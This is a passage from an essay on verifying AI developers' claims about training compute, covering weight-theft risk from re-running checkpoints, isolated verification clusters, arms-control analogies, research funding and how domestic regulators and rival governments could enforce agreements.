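Re-running is by far the most dangerous. A checkpoint from the last week of the run contains nearly everything the developer spent $694 million to produce. Without the optimiser's state and the 32-bit copies, the weights take up 4 terabytes and would fit on two of the $90 drives. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service might want the weights. IFP says well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal weights from AI companies, so the developer's own copy isn't safe either. But every copy a verifier holds gives thieves another target.

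Choi and colleagues suggest an isolated cluster, and the safest place for it is a locked room in the developer's building. Both sides would inspect the machines before use, and only the result would leave the room. According to Baker and colleagues, the two sides can choose how much information leaves, from a single yes or no upwards. Human auditors who need to see more could work in physical isolation. An AI auditor might eventually do the same work and then have its memory wiped, though both sides would first have to trust it.

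Locked rooms also raise the cost, because equipment that has held one developer's weights can't easily move to another's building. Each developer would need its own cluster, which would cost about $19 million for 512 chips. A shared cluster at a neutral site would be cheaper per run, but developers would have to send their weights there.

Checking a reinforcement learning run could also expose other people's secrets, because the training data may include conversations with customers. Baker and colleagues note that some companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data, which conflicts with storing it for a verifier. They suggest keeping such data for only a few days, storing it in the owner's country, or letting large customers keep the records themselves.

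### The arms-control argument

Some scholars of arms control think better engineering cannot remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy. An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. It begins with Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that arms control is so rare because the access a state must give to show it is complying can also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building, as they do in an AI data centre.

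The article's example is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate and how much spying to risk, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

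War on the Rocks argues that as software gets better at spotting a forbidden AI training run, it also gets better at extracting secrets from harmless records. A series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected side must also consider what its rival's future AI systems might infer from records stored today.

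Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, accept this trade-off but think design can greatly reduce it. They propose installing verification-only hardware in data centres and building a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, where sensitive checks would run without either side seeing the other's data. They make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can easily spread training over many sites and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same chips. Even so, they conclude that rules on data-centre computing, which nobody could verify today, could become verifiable within about five years of serious effort.

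The two positions are closer than they look, because they concern different secrets. If a neutral cluster gives one yes-or-no answer a week, the example run produces about 21 bits, far too few to carry 4 terabytes of weights. Narrow outputs therefore protect well against theft, provided the hardware really is as narrow as its designers say. But anyone who sees the answers begin in March and stop in July still knows when the run took place and roughly how long it was. A government that regards the timing as a military secret would object to that, however good the cryptography is.

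War on the Rocks calls it conjecture that monitoring could confirm compliance without exposing secrets against a determined state, which is fair for now. Practice inspections would be a cheap way to test the idea. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving secrets away. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the head of Amodo Design (writing as tomsmilton), proposes doing the same in British data centres.

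### Who pays for the research

Funding for this work has so far come mainly from philanthropists, with some from governments. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 for research on flexHEGs, the guarantee processors that would sit beside AI chips. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Other grants are much smaller. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant of about $8,000 a month for a researcher working with Peigné-Lefebvre and Nguyen on proofs of FLOP counts.

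tomsmilton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. IFP, using a looser definition, counts barely 50 people. At $1.33 to the pound, £15 million is about $20 million, or roughly what it would cost to re-run 3% of the example run once.

Two small companies are building pilots. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of NVIDIA H200s and re-running samples of its work. Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Both companies would profit from a larger market, and tomsmilton acknowledges he is promoting his own business.

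Proposed spending is much larger than current spending. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would share test hardware, fund research and build a pilot data centre. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also wants programmes at two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use their chips. Prizes would go to teams that cheat undetected or prove that another team has cheated. The contest would address the biggest gap in the evidence, which is that researchers have mostly tested their methods against disguises they invented themselves.

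In Britain, tomsmilton proposes a £10 million project and a verification team at AISI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the country could develop new verification capabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Spending a tenth of that on verification would nearly double the total that tomsmilton thinks the world has spent on it.

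### Domestic regulators and rival governments

A domestic regulator may need none of this technology. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make enforcement feasible within one country. A court can order a company to hand over its logs and can question its staff under oath. There are many people to question. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, excluding most of the people who build and run the data centres.

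Large penalties can also deter lying when detection is unlikely. Suppose a developer would gain $70 million by hiding a tenth of the example run, and document checks have a 20% chance of catching it. Any penalty above $350 million would make the lie unprofitable on average. Raising the penalty costs the regulator nothing, while raising the chance of detection could cost millions. This reasoning fails if managers think the lead they would gain is worth more than any fine, or if the regulator is reluctant to punish an important company. Still, for most claims about total compute, it seems sensible to start by spending $1.2 million on auditors' time and to re-run training only when the documents are inconsistent.

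Rival governments can't rely on courts. The chip designer, the cloud company and the developer may all be helping their government to cheat, and an employee who reports it may go to prison, so documents from such a country are weak evidence on their own. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Even $133 million to check one run is cheap by comparison.

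Not every deal between rivals requires near-certainty. A cap on training requires strong proof because a cheat could gain a lasting lead. An agreement to warn each other of large runs requires less, and according to War on the Rocks, it is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. Intelligence agencies could supply part of the evidence for such a deal while the technology matures, as IFP also recommends.

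The European Commission is in between, because it can demand documents from an American developer but needs American consent to inspect a data centre in Texas. If the US government cooperates, the Commission can use the cheap methods of a domestic regulator. If it doesn't, the Commission must either accept the developer's documents or make technical checks a condition of selling in Europe.
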